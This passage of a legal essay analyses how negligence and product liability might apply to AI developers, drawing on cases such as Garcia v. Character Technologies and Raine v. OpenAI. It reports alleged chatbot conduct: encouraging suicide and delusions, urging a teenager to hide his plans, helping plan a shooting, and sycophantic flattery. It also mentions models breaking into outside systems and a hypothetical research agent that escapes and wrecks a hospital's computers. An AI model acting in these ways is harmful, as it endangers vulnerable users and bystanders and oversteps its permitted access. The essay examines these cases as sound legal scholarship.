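Judges would have to decide which wrongs to include. Ramakrishnan would consider adding the disclosure of private facts, unauthorised access to a database and even offers that a faulty sales agent should not have made. Each addition may be sensible, but together they would make negligence much less familiar to the companies and judges who apply it.

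### Inferring carelessness

Even when a developer owes a duty, proving that it was careless may be expensive. One lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, and that he then killed her. Ramakrishnan thinks lawyers in a case this extreme would probably find evidence of carelessness eventually. But the cost and uncertainty of the search may lead a victim's family to accept a smaller settlement or never sue. The family may also struggle to find an expert witness, because many specialists outside the leading AI companies used to work for them and may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

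He proposes letting a victim take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if she shows that a model plainly malfunctioned. The jury could then find the developer negligent, but wouldn't have to. This extends *res ipsa loquitur*, the rule Gladys Escola relied on after the bottle burst in her hand. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

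Courts could treat a model as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or if it violated a clear public expectation about safety. Encouraging a user to kill himself would meet either definition, while a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis would meet neither.

Ramakrishnan concedes that this would bring negligence "somewhat closer to strict liability in practice". Justice Traynor had made a similar point about *res ipsa loquitur* in *Escola*.

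With the numbers from the earlier example, the two rules could produce nearly the same liability. Suppose that all $50 million of expected harm comes from plain malfunctions, and that juries reject the developer's evidence of care nine times out of ten. The developer then expects to pay $45 million, which is still more than the $30 million it earns, so it holds the model back and the public loses its $40 million of benefits. For this kind of harm, the inference removes most of negligence's advantage in preserving external benefits.

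Ramakrishnan would answer that the developer in this example was probably careless. He argues that a plain malfunction strongly suggests the developer either failed to test for the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. That is persuasive if one company's chatbot encourages suicide and its competitors' chatbots almost never do, but less so when every leading developer has the same trouble. Several companies, for example, have disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. If even careful developers can't yet prevent a failure, the failure alone doesn't show who was careless.

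So the practical disagreement with Weil is narrower than it first appears, and mostly concerns a developer that took every precaution known at the time but whose model malfunctioned anyway. Strict liability would make this developer pay, while Ramakrishnan would let it try to persuade a jury that it wasn't negligent. He thinks even a small chance of success is worth preserving, partly because it gives a company some reason to be careful when the damages would be more than it could ever pay.

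Some scholars prefer negligence because its trials force companies to reveal how they behaved, and some studies have found that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it pays. Ramakrishnan isn't very worried that an inference of carelessness would weaken this advantage, because lawyers can win larger awards by showing that a company behaved badly. In the Raine case, for example, the family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But lawyers would have the same reason to look for such evidence under strict liability, so his answer also weakens this reason for preferring negligence.

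### Other reasons to resist new rules

Ramakrishnan wants careful courts to hold developers liable in more situations than they do now. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wants the law to leave general-purpose models alone. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, his attack on California's SB 1047, he distinguishes a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it into a blender or a guided bomb. Ng made the same comparison in a statement to the US Senate, arguing that people can say what they want from a medical device or a self-driving car and regulate it accordingly. Ramakrishnan quotes him as saying that only such applications should create liability, not the models underneath.

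On this view, the pedestrian could sue the company that made the courier's carts, but not the developer of a general model inside them. Ng's comparison explains why a motor manufacturer shouldn't be liable for a bomb that uses its motor, but it doesn't justify excusing the manufacturer if the motor catches fire in a blender, and ordinary law wouldn't excuse it. The distinction between models and applications also protects developers less than it seems to, because a company that offers its own model to the public as a chatbot has built an application.

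Ramakrishnan agrees with Ng in some cases. If a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, he thinks the developer shouldn't be liable for a resulting mistake unless it had reason to distrust the university. But he reaches this result by asking what the developer did wrong, and he rejects the idea that developers should never be liable for what others do with their models.

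Dean Ball worries about lawsuits in general. In Hyperdimensional, he calls America's expansion of strict liability for products a failure and suggests that AI policy might look to the more lenient standard of reasonable care. He has doubts about reasonable care too, and in a second Hyperdimensional essay he warns that definitions of liability tend to loosen over time and that software companies may soon lose the protection they have enjoyed in practice. He considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for immunity or firm limits on liability, or they could gain protection from lawsuits by following published best practices.

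Published standards would help with a weakness of negligence. Fathom, an organization where Ball has been a fellow, notes that jurors may have to decide whether a company's choice of safety tests ten years earlier was reasonable. By then the field will have changed so much that other companies will learn little from the verdict about what to do.

Ball's more adventurous idea is to replace most lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate for the developer and its business customers. The developer might promise generous cover to a florist and much less to a hospital, and would be immune from tort claims in return. A reader objected in the comments that this doesn't help an injured stranger, who has no contract with anyone. Ball says the contracts could provide for strangers, but the pedestrian's compensation would still depend on terms the developer and the courier firm had agreed without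 her, unless lawmakers set a minimum. Ball doesn't offer the scheme as an answer to catastrophes. He thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it may be premature to rely heavily on tort law while society is still forming its norms about AI. He fears that judges without technical knowledge could shape the technology in ways nobody intended. His objection applies to negligence as well as strict liability, because a judge has to know what is normal before deciding what is reasonable. According to Weil, Frazier also supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on many state AI laws. Weil replied that disagreement about the risks is a reason to use liability. Regulators have to agree on how dangerous a system is before they can set a rule for it, whereas a court can wait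 to see whom it injures, though waiting has a clear drawback if the first injury is a catastrophe.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to laws written for one technology, whatever standard of liability they adopt. He argues that legislators can't predict how a new technology will develop, that large companies will influence the rules, and that the rules will be hard to change when they become outdated. He thinks general law can usually cope. A Georgia court once held a telephone company liable for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory, even though nobody had meant to publish those words. Courts therefore don't need a new theory to deal with false statements by a chatbot.

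Dickinson calls strict liability a viable option for AI systems that physically injure people, provided that courts develop it from existing law. He would presumably dislike the Rhode Island bill because it is a statute about AI, though he might accept a similar result from a judge. His approach would leave the victims of the fraudulent email agent with no claim against a careless developer until a court decided to change existing law.

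He and Ramakrishnan both trust judges but disagree about regulation. In a 2024 article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. He now says that such capabilities are emerging. He has considered ways to strengthen liability, such as extra damages against developers that injure someone without having hired independent experts to investigate the risk, and making directors pay personally after a catastrophe. But he also wants regulation, because he doubts that these penalties would make developers investigate their models thoroughly enough.

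## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

Software is a product under the new European directive, but American law mostly leaves judges to decide whether it is. If a chatbot is a product, the woman who damaged her liver after it told her to take twice the safe dose of a medicine can argue that its design was defective without finding out which employee was careless. She may also be able to sue the company that supplied the underlying model. If the chatbot is a service, she will usually have to prove negligence, as she would against a doctor who gave her the same advice. She may lose either claim if the chatbot's answer counts as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict expression, including a court's power to order someone to pay for what they said.

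The legal difference between a product and a service is smaller than it sounds, since most states judge a product's design by a standard close to negligence. But a plaintiff who sues for negligence must also show that the company owed her a duty of care, and chatbot companies dispute that they owe one.

### Why judges left out services, software and books

Section 402A of the Second Restatement doesn't define a product, but an official comment lists examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, when they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

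Judges excluded services from strict liability largely because the reasons for it didn't apply to them. An architect works for one client at a time, adapts the work to that client and can explain afterwards what went wrong. The architect also doesn't have thousands of buyers of the same product over whom to spread the cost of an accident. Software written for one company's payroll was much the same. If it failed, the company usually lost only money, and its contract with the programmer determined who bore the loss.

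Most of these reasons apply only weakly to a chatbot. Millions of people use the same model, and they can't inspect it or bargain over its terms, so its developer is more like the bottler in Gladys Escola's case than like an architect. One reason still partly applies, because a chatbot composes each answer for the person who asked, while everyone who buys a particular drill gets the same drill.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that they couldn't bring a product liability claim against the publisher, because their complaint was about the ideas in the book, not its paper and binding. The judges feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every error, however careful they had been. The negligence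 claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

The *Winter* court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, as other judges had held, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot could count as a product or not, depending on how it is used. Someone who photographs a mushroom and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to eat is using the chatbot much as a pilot uses a chart, while discussing the meaning of life with it is closer to reading a book.

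### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, had to consider whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case before either side had presented evidence, so the facts in the *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) are Garcia's allegations, which Conway had to treat as true.

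Setzer started using the app in April 2023, when it was still rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one. He gave up basketball and spent more time alone in his room. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, told the character that he could come home to her, received an encouraging reply, and killed himself moments later.

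The company argued that its app was a service, while Garcia said it had aspects of both a service and a product. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. Earlier plaintiffs had lost product claims that blamed video games and Dungeons & Dragons for deaths. But in *Brookes v. Lyft*, the case about the distracting app, a Florida court had separated the app from the ideas it conveyed, and Conway did the same.

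Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design. The app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and had characters that stuttered, said "uhm" and appeared to type. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

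An age check is easy to classify as design, because it works the same way whatever the characters say. The human mannerisms are harder to classify. An engineer may have chosen to make a character stutter, but stuttering is also part of how a fictional character expresses itself. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken broadly, this reasoning would let a plaintiff recover for almost any content if she could name a design choice that led to it. Printing a mushroom guide without hiring a fact-checker is also a choice, and the readers in *Winter* couldn't sue over that.

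The problem is worse for claims about training, because training affects nearly every sentence a chatbot writes. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, a lawyer could describe the error either as a false statement or as the result of poor training data. If courts accept the second description, the exception for ideas will do little to protect AI companies. If they reject it, product law will cover a chatbot's menus and age checks but not the model, the part most likely to cause harm.

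Conway also allowed the negligence claims to continue. She held that by releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control, and so owed a duty to reduce the risk or protect people from it. That reasoning doesn't depend on calling the app a product, so it could also help people whose product claims fail. She wasn't persuaded, however, that the company owed Setzer a duty merely because it controlled a chatbot aimed at children.

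Conway kept Google in the case as a possible component maker. Garcia alleged that the chatbot company's founders had built the underlying model while working at Google, and that Google later supplied computing power that the app couldn't have existed without. The ruling gives some support to Sharkey's view that the maker of a foundation model can be liable for the finished product. But Conway distinguished supplying a component from merely publishing technology that somebody else imitates, which wouldn't have been enough.

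### The speech defence

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, including negligence. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so they relied on users' right to receive what it writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who weren't allowed to buy its beer, and she thought Character Technologies was in a similar position.

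The company still had to show that a chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, and conversations with them to conversations between people on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway answered that the question was how chatbots were similar to these things, not whether they were. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas, for example through dialogue and plot. The company hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, were speech.

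Conway found some guidance in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position, the algorithm carries out their choice about what to express. Barrett wondered whether the same would be true if they told an AI tool to remove anything "hateful" and let it decide what that meant. Conway thought Character A.I. was closer to the second case. She was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech at that stage.

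The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the company's attempt to appeal immediately. FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". The American Enterprise Institute essay *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* finds a great deal of precedent for the company's position. Courts have repeatedly used the First Amendment to dismiss, before hearing any evidence, claims that blamed media companies for suicides and killings, including some by children.

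Those precedents may not fit chatbots well. A songwriter or game designer decides what the audience will hear or see, but Garcia didn't allege that anyone at Character Technologies had written the messages her son received. On the other hand, if the First Amendment protects readers, it isn't obvious why a paragraph should need a human author to be protected. People can learn from a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule or a poem even if no one meant to teach them.

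A judge could accept that chatbots produce speech and still allow part of a case like Garcia's. A claim about a missing age check, for example, doesn't depend on the ideas a chatbot expresses, though a company might object that requiring age checks restricts adults' access to ideas. The speech defence would be much stronger against a claim that a chatbot should never have expressed a certain opinion.

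AI companies may also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many lawsuits over content that other people provide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists this as a possible defence. This defence seems poorly suited to text that a company's own model generates.

### What Conway did not decide

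Conway's ruling doesn't bind other judges. She was deciding only whether Garcia could continue her lawsuit, so she didn't find that the app was defective or that it had caused Setzer's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, criticises her conclusion that Google might have known it was helping to distribute a defective product. That conclusion relied partly on concerns that Google employees had raised by 2021, and at such an early stage of the case she couldn't consider evidence of anything Google had done about them since.

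She refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Lawyers describe the result differently. National Law Review reports that she found the chatbot to be a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. Her words support National Law Review's description, but only for claims about defects in the app.

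### Social media and ride-hailing

Judges had already disagreed about social media. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (March 2023), a California state judge dismissed a claim of negligent design because Facebook was more like a service than a product. The judge didn't consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm might be a product by itself.

Later that year, two judges in California handling large groups of lawsuits over harm to young users reached different answers. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products, but let the plaintiffs continue with negligence claims. In the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each feature the plaintiffs complained about was more like a tangible object or an idea, rather than classifying a whole platform. Conway's approach in *Garcia* is close to hers.

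Despite Kuhl's ruling, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 to a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her as a child. The jury decided claims of negligence, including failure to warn, and not strict products liability. No plaintiff in *Garcia* or the social media rulings of 2023 had obtained a finding of fault after a trial, but this finding doesn't support the argument that software is a product. If anything, it suggests that plaintiffs can win without that argument when they have good evidence of carelessness.

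Courts have been more willing to call Lyft's app a product. After *Brookes*, the Missouri Court of Appeals allowed product claims over the app to proceed in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a case about the killing of a Lyft driver. An appeal court's decision carries more weight than a trial judge's. But Lyft's app mainly matches drivers with passengers, which few people would call an exchange of ideas, so *Ameer* doesn't resolve the hardest question about chatbots.

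### The ChatGPT cases

The largest group of chatbot lawsuits is in California. In San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February, including the Raine family's. He paused them until a trial judge was assigned and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review.

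In asking for coordination, lawyers for several of the plaintiffs said that ChatGPT makes users psychologically dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, affirming whatever the user feels and keeping conversations going. Most of these complaints are about how the system behaves with everyone rather than about a particular message, so they are easier to present as design defects under Conway's approach. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI tested the system too little and failed to warn people about it.

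By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). More followed in October, including one concerning Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that he then killed himself.

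If the allegations are true, the case will be a harder test of Conway's distinction than *Garcia* was. Philosophers have published similarly bleak views of life, and an American court would probably not make their publishers pay for a reader's death. The family has a better chance if it focuses on how OpenAI let the system behave with a child. The complaint does this in part, by alleging that the safeguards were insufficient and that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking.

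Mondaq's article reports that the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in the Raine case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

State and federal judges may again disagree, this time in cases over the same deaths. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. His mother's estate is suing in the San Francisco proceeding. His own estate has a separate federal case, which is also going ahead, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

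The speech defence has come up in a Florida federal court. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 attack at Florida State University in which he killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, Law360 reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

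### Lawsuits by the states

State governments have found a way to sue that depends less on how a chatbot is classified. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. As evidence of harm, the states allege that ChatGPT assisted violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. Florida's suit is based on similar concerns.

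Texas then sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law. The state alleges that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

A deception claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so a court can decide it without calling ChatGPT a product. The speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. But the states still have to prove that the company's claims were misleading, and any penalties they win won't necessarily compensate the people who were hurt.

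### Models that nobody sold

Even if every American court called AI a product, some victims would have no product claim. Section 402A applies to people who sell products, and the 1998 Restatement to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute them. Courts have interpreted this fairly generously. Florida, for example, applies strict liability to companies that lease out goods, and free samples can count as distribution. So a chatbot that is free or paid for monthly is probably covered. The app Setzer used was free, with a premium version for $9.99 a month, and Conway didn't treat that as an obstacle.

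The requirement matters more when a developer uses a model only inside its own company. Suppose it builds an agent to help with its research, and the agent escapes and wrecks a hospital's computers. The developer hasn't sold or supplied the agent to anyone, so the hospital is in much the same position as a pedestrian hit by a prototype car on its way to a test track. The hospital can sue for negligence, but probably not for a defective product, even if the developer sells a nearly identical agent to the public.

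Traynor's reasons for strict liability make this result hard to justify, since most of them apply to the hospital as well as to a customer. Courts already protect bystanders who never bought the product that injured them. But the case for strict liability also rested partly on the maker inviting people to rely on the product, and the developer hasn't invited anyone to rely on the agent. European law covers products that a company builds for its own use, but it doesn't cover a hospital's losses.

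Stolen weights raise a similar problem. If thieves copy a developer's model and use it to attack a bank, the developer hasn't put that copy on the market, even if it sells access to the same model. The bank could argue that the developer guarded the weights carelessly. The comparison with explosives would help the bank more if a court accepted it. In *Yukon Equipment*, the court held the owner of explosives strictly liable for storing them, even though thieves had set them off.

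A university that publishes a model's weights for other researchers isn't doing so as a business. Section 402A has a similar exception for people who don't sell products for a living, and its official comment gives the example of someone who sells a neighbour a jar of homemade jam. As in Europe, a company that gives away weights for commercial reasons would find it harder to use the exception. If another company builds the university's model into a medical app, a patient can still sue that company over the finished product. But someone harmed by a person who downloaded the model and ran it at home would have no commercial seller to sue. A law declaring that software is a product wouldn't help that victim unless it also covered people who give software away.

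## What counts as a defect in a trained system

A plaintiff who persuades a judge that a chatbot is a product still has to show that it was defective. An expert can check most machines against their design. If a car's brakes fail, for example, the engineers' plans show how thick the discs should have been and how quickly they should have stopped the car. No one writes such a plan for most of what a chatbot does. Its developer chooses the data and the training method, and an automated process then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, by trial and error. Ramakrishnan describes the weights as "discovered rather than designed". Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a sensible answer one time and a dangerous one the next.

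### The claims in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided in it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. They allege that it gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They claim that OpenAI is liable for a defective design and for failing to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

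They blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Like the other families, they object to its memory, its imitation of empathy and its habit of agreeing with the user. They also allege that OpenAI twice weakened its instructions on self-harm. Under a July 2022 guideline quoted by TIME, the chatbot had to refuse these conversations with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Just before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to stay in the conversation but not to encourage self-harm.

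The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. They also allege that Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits their theory but doesn't prove it, since a boy in growing distress might have talked to the chatbot more anyway.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI as saying that its tests had covered users' mental health and that GPT-4o had passed.

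OpenAI also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by LexisNexis. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI's usage policies forbid people to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But OpenAI will have trouble calling conversations about suicide unforeseeable when it has written rules for them.

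The two sides also disagree about what the conversations show. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected portions that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not check either account. No court has yet decided whether GPT-4o was defective.

### Whether a rare bad answer is a manufacturing defect

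Gladys Escola's bottle was weaker than the bottles the company meant to sell. Someone who gets a rare, dangerous answer from a chatbot might argue that the answer reflects a manufacturing defect, as the weak bottle did. Winning that argument would help their case, because strict liability still applies in full to manufacturing defects.

It would also matter to many people. A filing in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million of them got a seriously harmful answer each week, that would be more than 700 people.

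But those 700 people would have used the same model as everybody else. The same weights produced both the harmful and the harmless answers, so nobody received a faulty copy. A tendency to go wrong once in a million times is then part of the design. Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to see it this way. The Raines describe ChatGPT as "functioning exactly as designed", deny that Adam's death resulted from a glitch, and do not claim a manufacturing defect. In a separate complaint, Tech Justice Law Project (2025) names GPT-4o as the defective product that injured another user, Jacob Irwin.

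A plaintiff could reply that the intended design includes the developer's written instructions. OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to encourage self-harm, so a message that encouraged it departed from the design, much as a weak bottle departs from the bottler's specification. But the instructions describe what OpenAI hoped the model would do, and nobody had worked out how to make it do so every time. Holding developers strictly to such instructions would also encourage them to write vaguer ones, because a message encouraging self-harm would not depart from a design that didn't mention self-harm.

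The term "manufacturing defect" fits better when one copy goes wrong, for example because a technician installs a damaged file on one server or accidentally leaves its safety filter off. Otherwise, a court will probably treat a bad answer as evidence about the design.

### What an ordinary user expects

California courts let a plaintiff prove a design defect by either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's Supreme Court reserved the consumer-expectations test for cases in which ordinary users know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Drivers know that a parked car shouldn't catch fire, but not how its floor should bend in a collision at an unusual angle, so a jury needs experts to help it judge the floor's design.

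It is harder to say what an ordinary user would expect from a chatbot than from a car, because companies offer the same system as both an expert and a companion. Suppose a man tells it that his neighbours are sending him messages through their curtains. He might expect a companion to listen sympathetically and an expert to tell him that it probably isn't true. Extreme cases are easier to judge. Nobody who gives a teenager a homework helper expects it to help him plan his death, and if the Raines prove their account, a jury wouldn't need an engineer to explain what was wrong.

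People's expectations may also be a poor guide to safety, because people like being flattered. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), which Ramakrishnan cites, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

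A flattering chatbot may therefore give users what they expect and still harm them. But the experiments measured attitudes to ordinary quarrels and don't show how often flattery leads to serious injury.

The test works even less well for bystanders. Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother, whom he killed, may have had no expectations of ChatGPT. Ramakrishnan points to *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer over a bomb made from its product. The victim couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that reasoned similarly about a chatbot would consider only its users' expectations. European law avoids most of this problem because its test is the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect, whether or not that person bought the product.

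### The safer alternative

For most complaints about a chatbot's design, then, the risk-utility test will matter more. Under the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the plaintiff must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the product was made, how much that design would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had.

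New York's courts weigh similar factors, as well as how useful the product is to the public and whether the user knew of the danger, according to *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025).

Lawyers have already applied these tests to complicated software in cars. O'Neill and Damsky describe *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), in which a bystander died in a crash involving a car on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. A federal judge let the claim about Autopilot's design go to trial because expert evidence gave a reasonable basis for thinking that a defect had substantially contributed to the crash. But it is much easier to say what Autopilot should have done than what a chatbot should tell someone in despair.

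The Raines can point to two fairly concrete alternative designs. One is the old rule that made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. The other is a tool that cuts a user off. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already used this kind of tool to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If these allegations are true, OpenAI had already built both designs, whereas plaintiffs often have to come up with a safer design themselves and pay an expert to show that it would work.

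That would show the designs were feasible, but a jury would still have to consider their disadvantages. A girl who tells a chatbot that she wants to die, and gets the reply "I can't answer that", may close the app and tell nobody else. Despair is also harder to recognise than a request for the text of a novel, and a crude filter would block students writing about *Hamlet* and nurses asking about overdoses.

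Research suggests that some models handle these conversations much better than others. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested each of eight models in 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which an imaginary user became steadily more deluded. The models tended to go along with the delusions, and suggested help or caution in only about a third of the turns that called for it. In 51 of the 128 conversations, they suggested neither.

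The eight models' scores varied widely, which would help a plaintiff, because a competitor's better model is good evidence that a safer design exists. But the imaginary user followed a script whatever the model replied, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to a real person.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o when clinicians compared their answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model followed OpenAI's policy 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5.

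These are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them itself, on cases it had deliberately chosen to be hard. Halving the bad answers also may not halve the injuries. The timing is another problem for the Raines, because the updated GPT-5 appeared about seventeen months after GPT-4o, and its success doesn't prove that OpenAI could have built something as safe in May 2024.

### Putting a price on usefulness

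Some invented figures illustrate how a jury might apply the risk-utility test. Suppose a safeguard ends a conversation and displays a crisis line number whenever it detects signs of danger. It would prevent 12 serious injuries a year, which the court values at $10 million each, for a benefit of $120 million a year. It costs $30 million a year to run. It also interrupts 30 million harmless conversations a year, including those of the nurses and the students studying *Hamlet*.

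If each interruption costs the user $2 in usefulness, the total loss is $60 million. The safeguard then costs $90 million in all and prevents $120 million of harm, so the chatbot is defective without it. If each interruption costs the user $5, the loss is $150 million and the safeguard costs $180 million, so leaving it out is not a defect. The verdict changes at $3 per interruption.

The company's accountants can find the $30 million in their records, and researchers can at least try to estimate the number of injuries. Interrupted conversations, however, have no market price. An expert for the family could value each one at $2 and an expert for the company could value it at $5, and the jury would have little basis for choosing between them, even though the case depends on that choice.

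When the evidence is this thin, the result may depend on who has to prove the figure. California's instruction puts that burden on the company, so the company loses if the jury can't decide. A state that follows the 1998 Restatement puts it on the plaintiff, so the same family could well lose there with the same evidence.

If the complaint is about flattery, the company would be wrong to measure the chatbot's usefulness by how much people like or use it. The people in Cheng's experiments preferred the answers that made them less willing to end their quarrels, so a jury that relied on their ratings would count the alleged defect as a benefit. The Raines make a related allegation, that OpenAI chose its instructions to keep people talking. Time spent talking to a chatbot benefits its owner, but the jury has to decide whether it also benefits the user.

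### Testing and monitoring

Ramakrishnan's main objection to using product law for AI is that the jury instruction on design defects focuses jurors on the finished product, when the problem may be how the company tested or supervised it. He accepts that some complaints fit product law. For example, if a developer instructs its model to please the user above all, and the model then endorses a man's psychotic beliefs, a jury can sensibly consider an alternative model with different instructions.

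But the model's instructions might be faultless, and the developer might have tested too little to discover that the model ignored them. It then seems odd to ask the jury about the cost of "an alternative design", because the family's complaint is that the developer, OpenAI for example, should have spent another month testing. Ramakrishnan thinks the jury instruction on negligence is much clearer here, because it has jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

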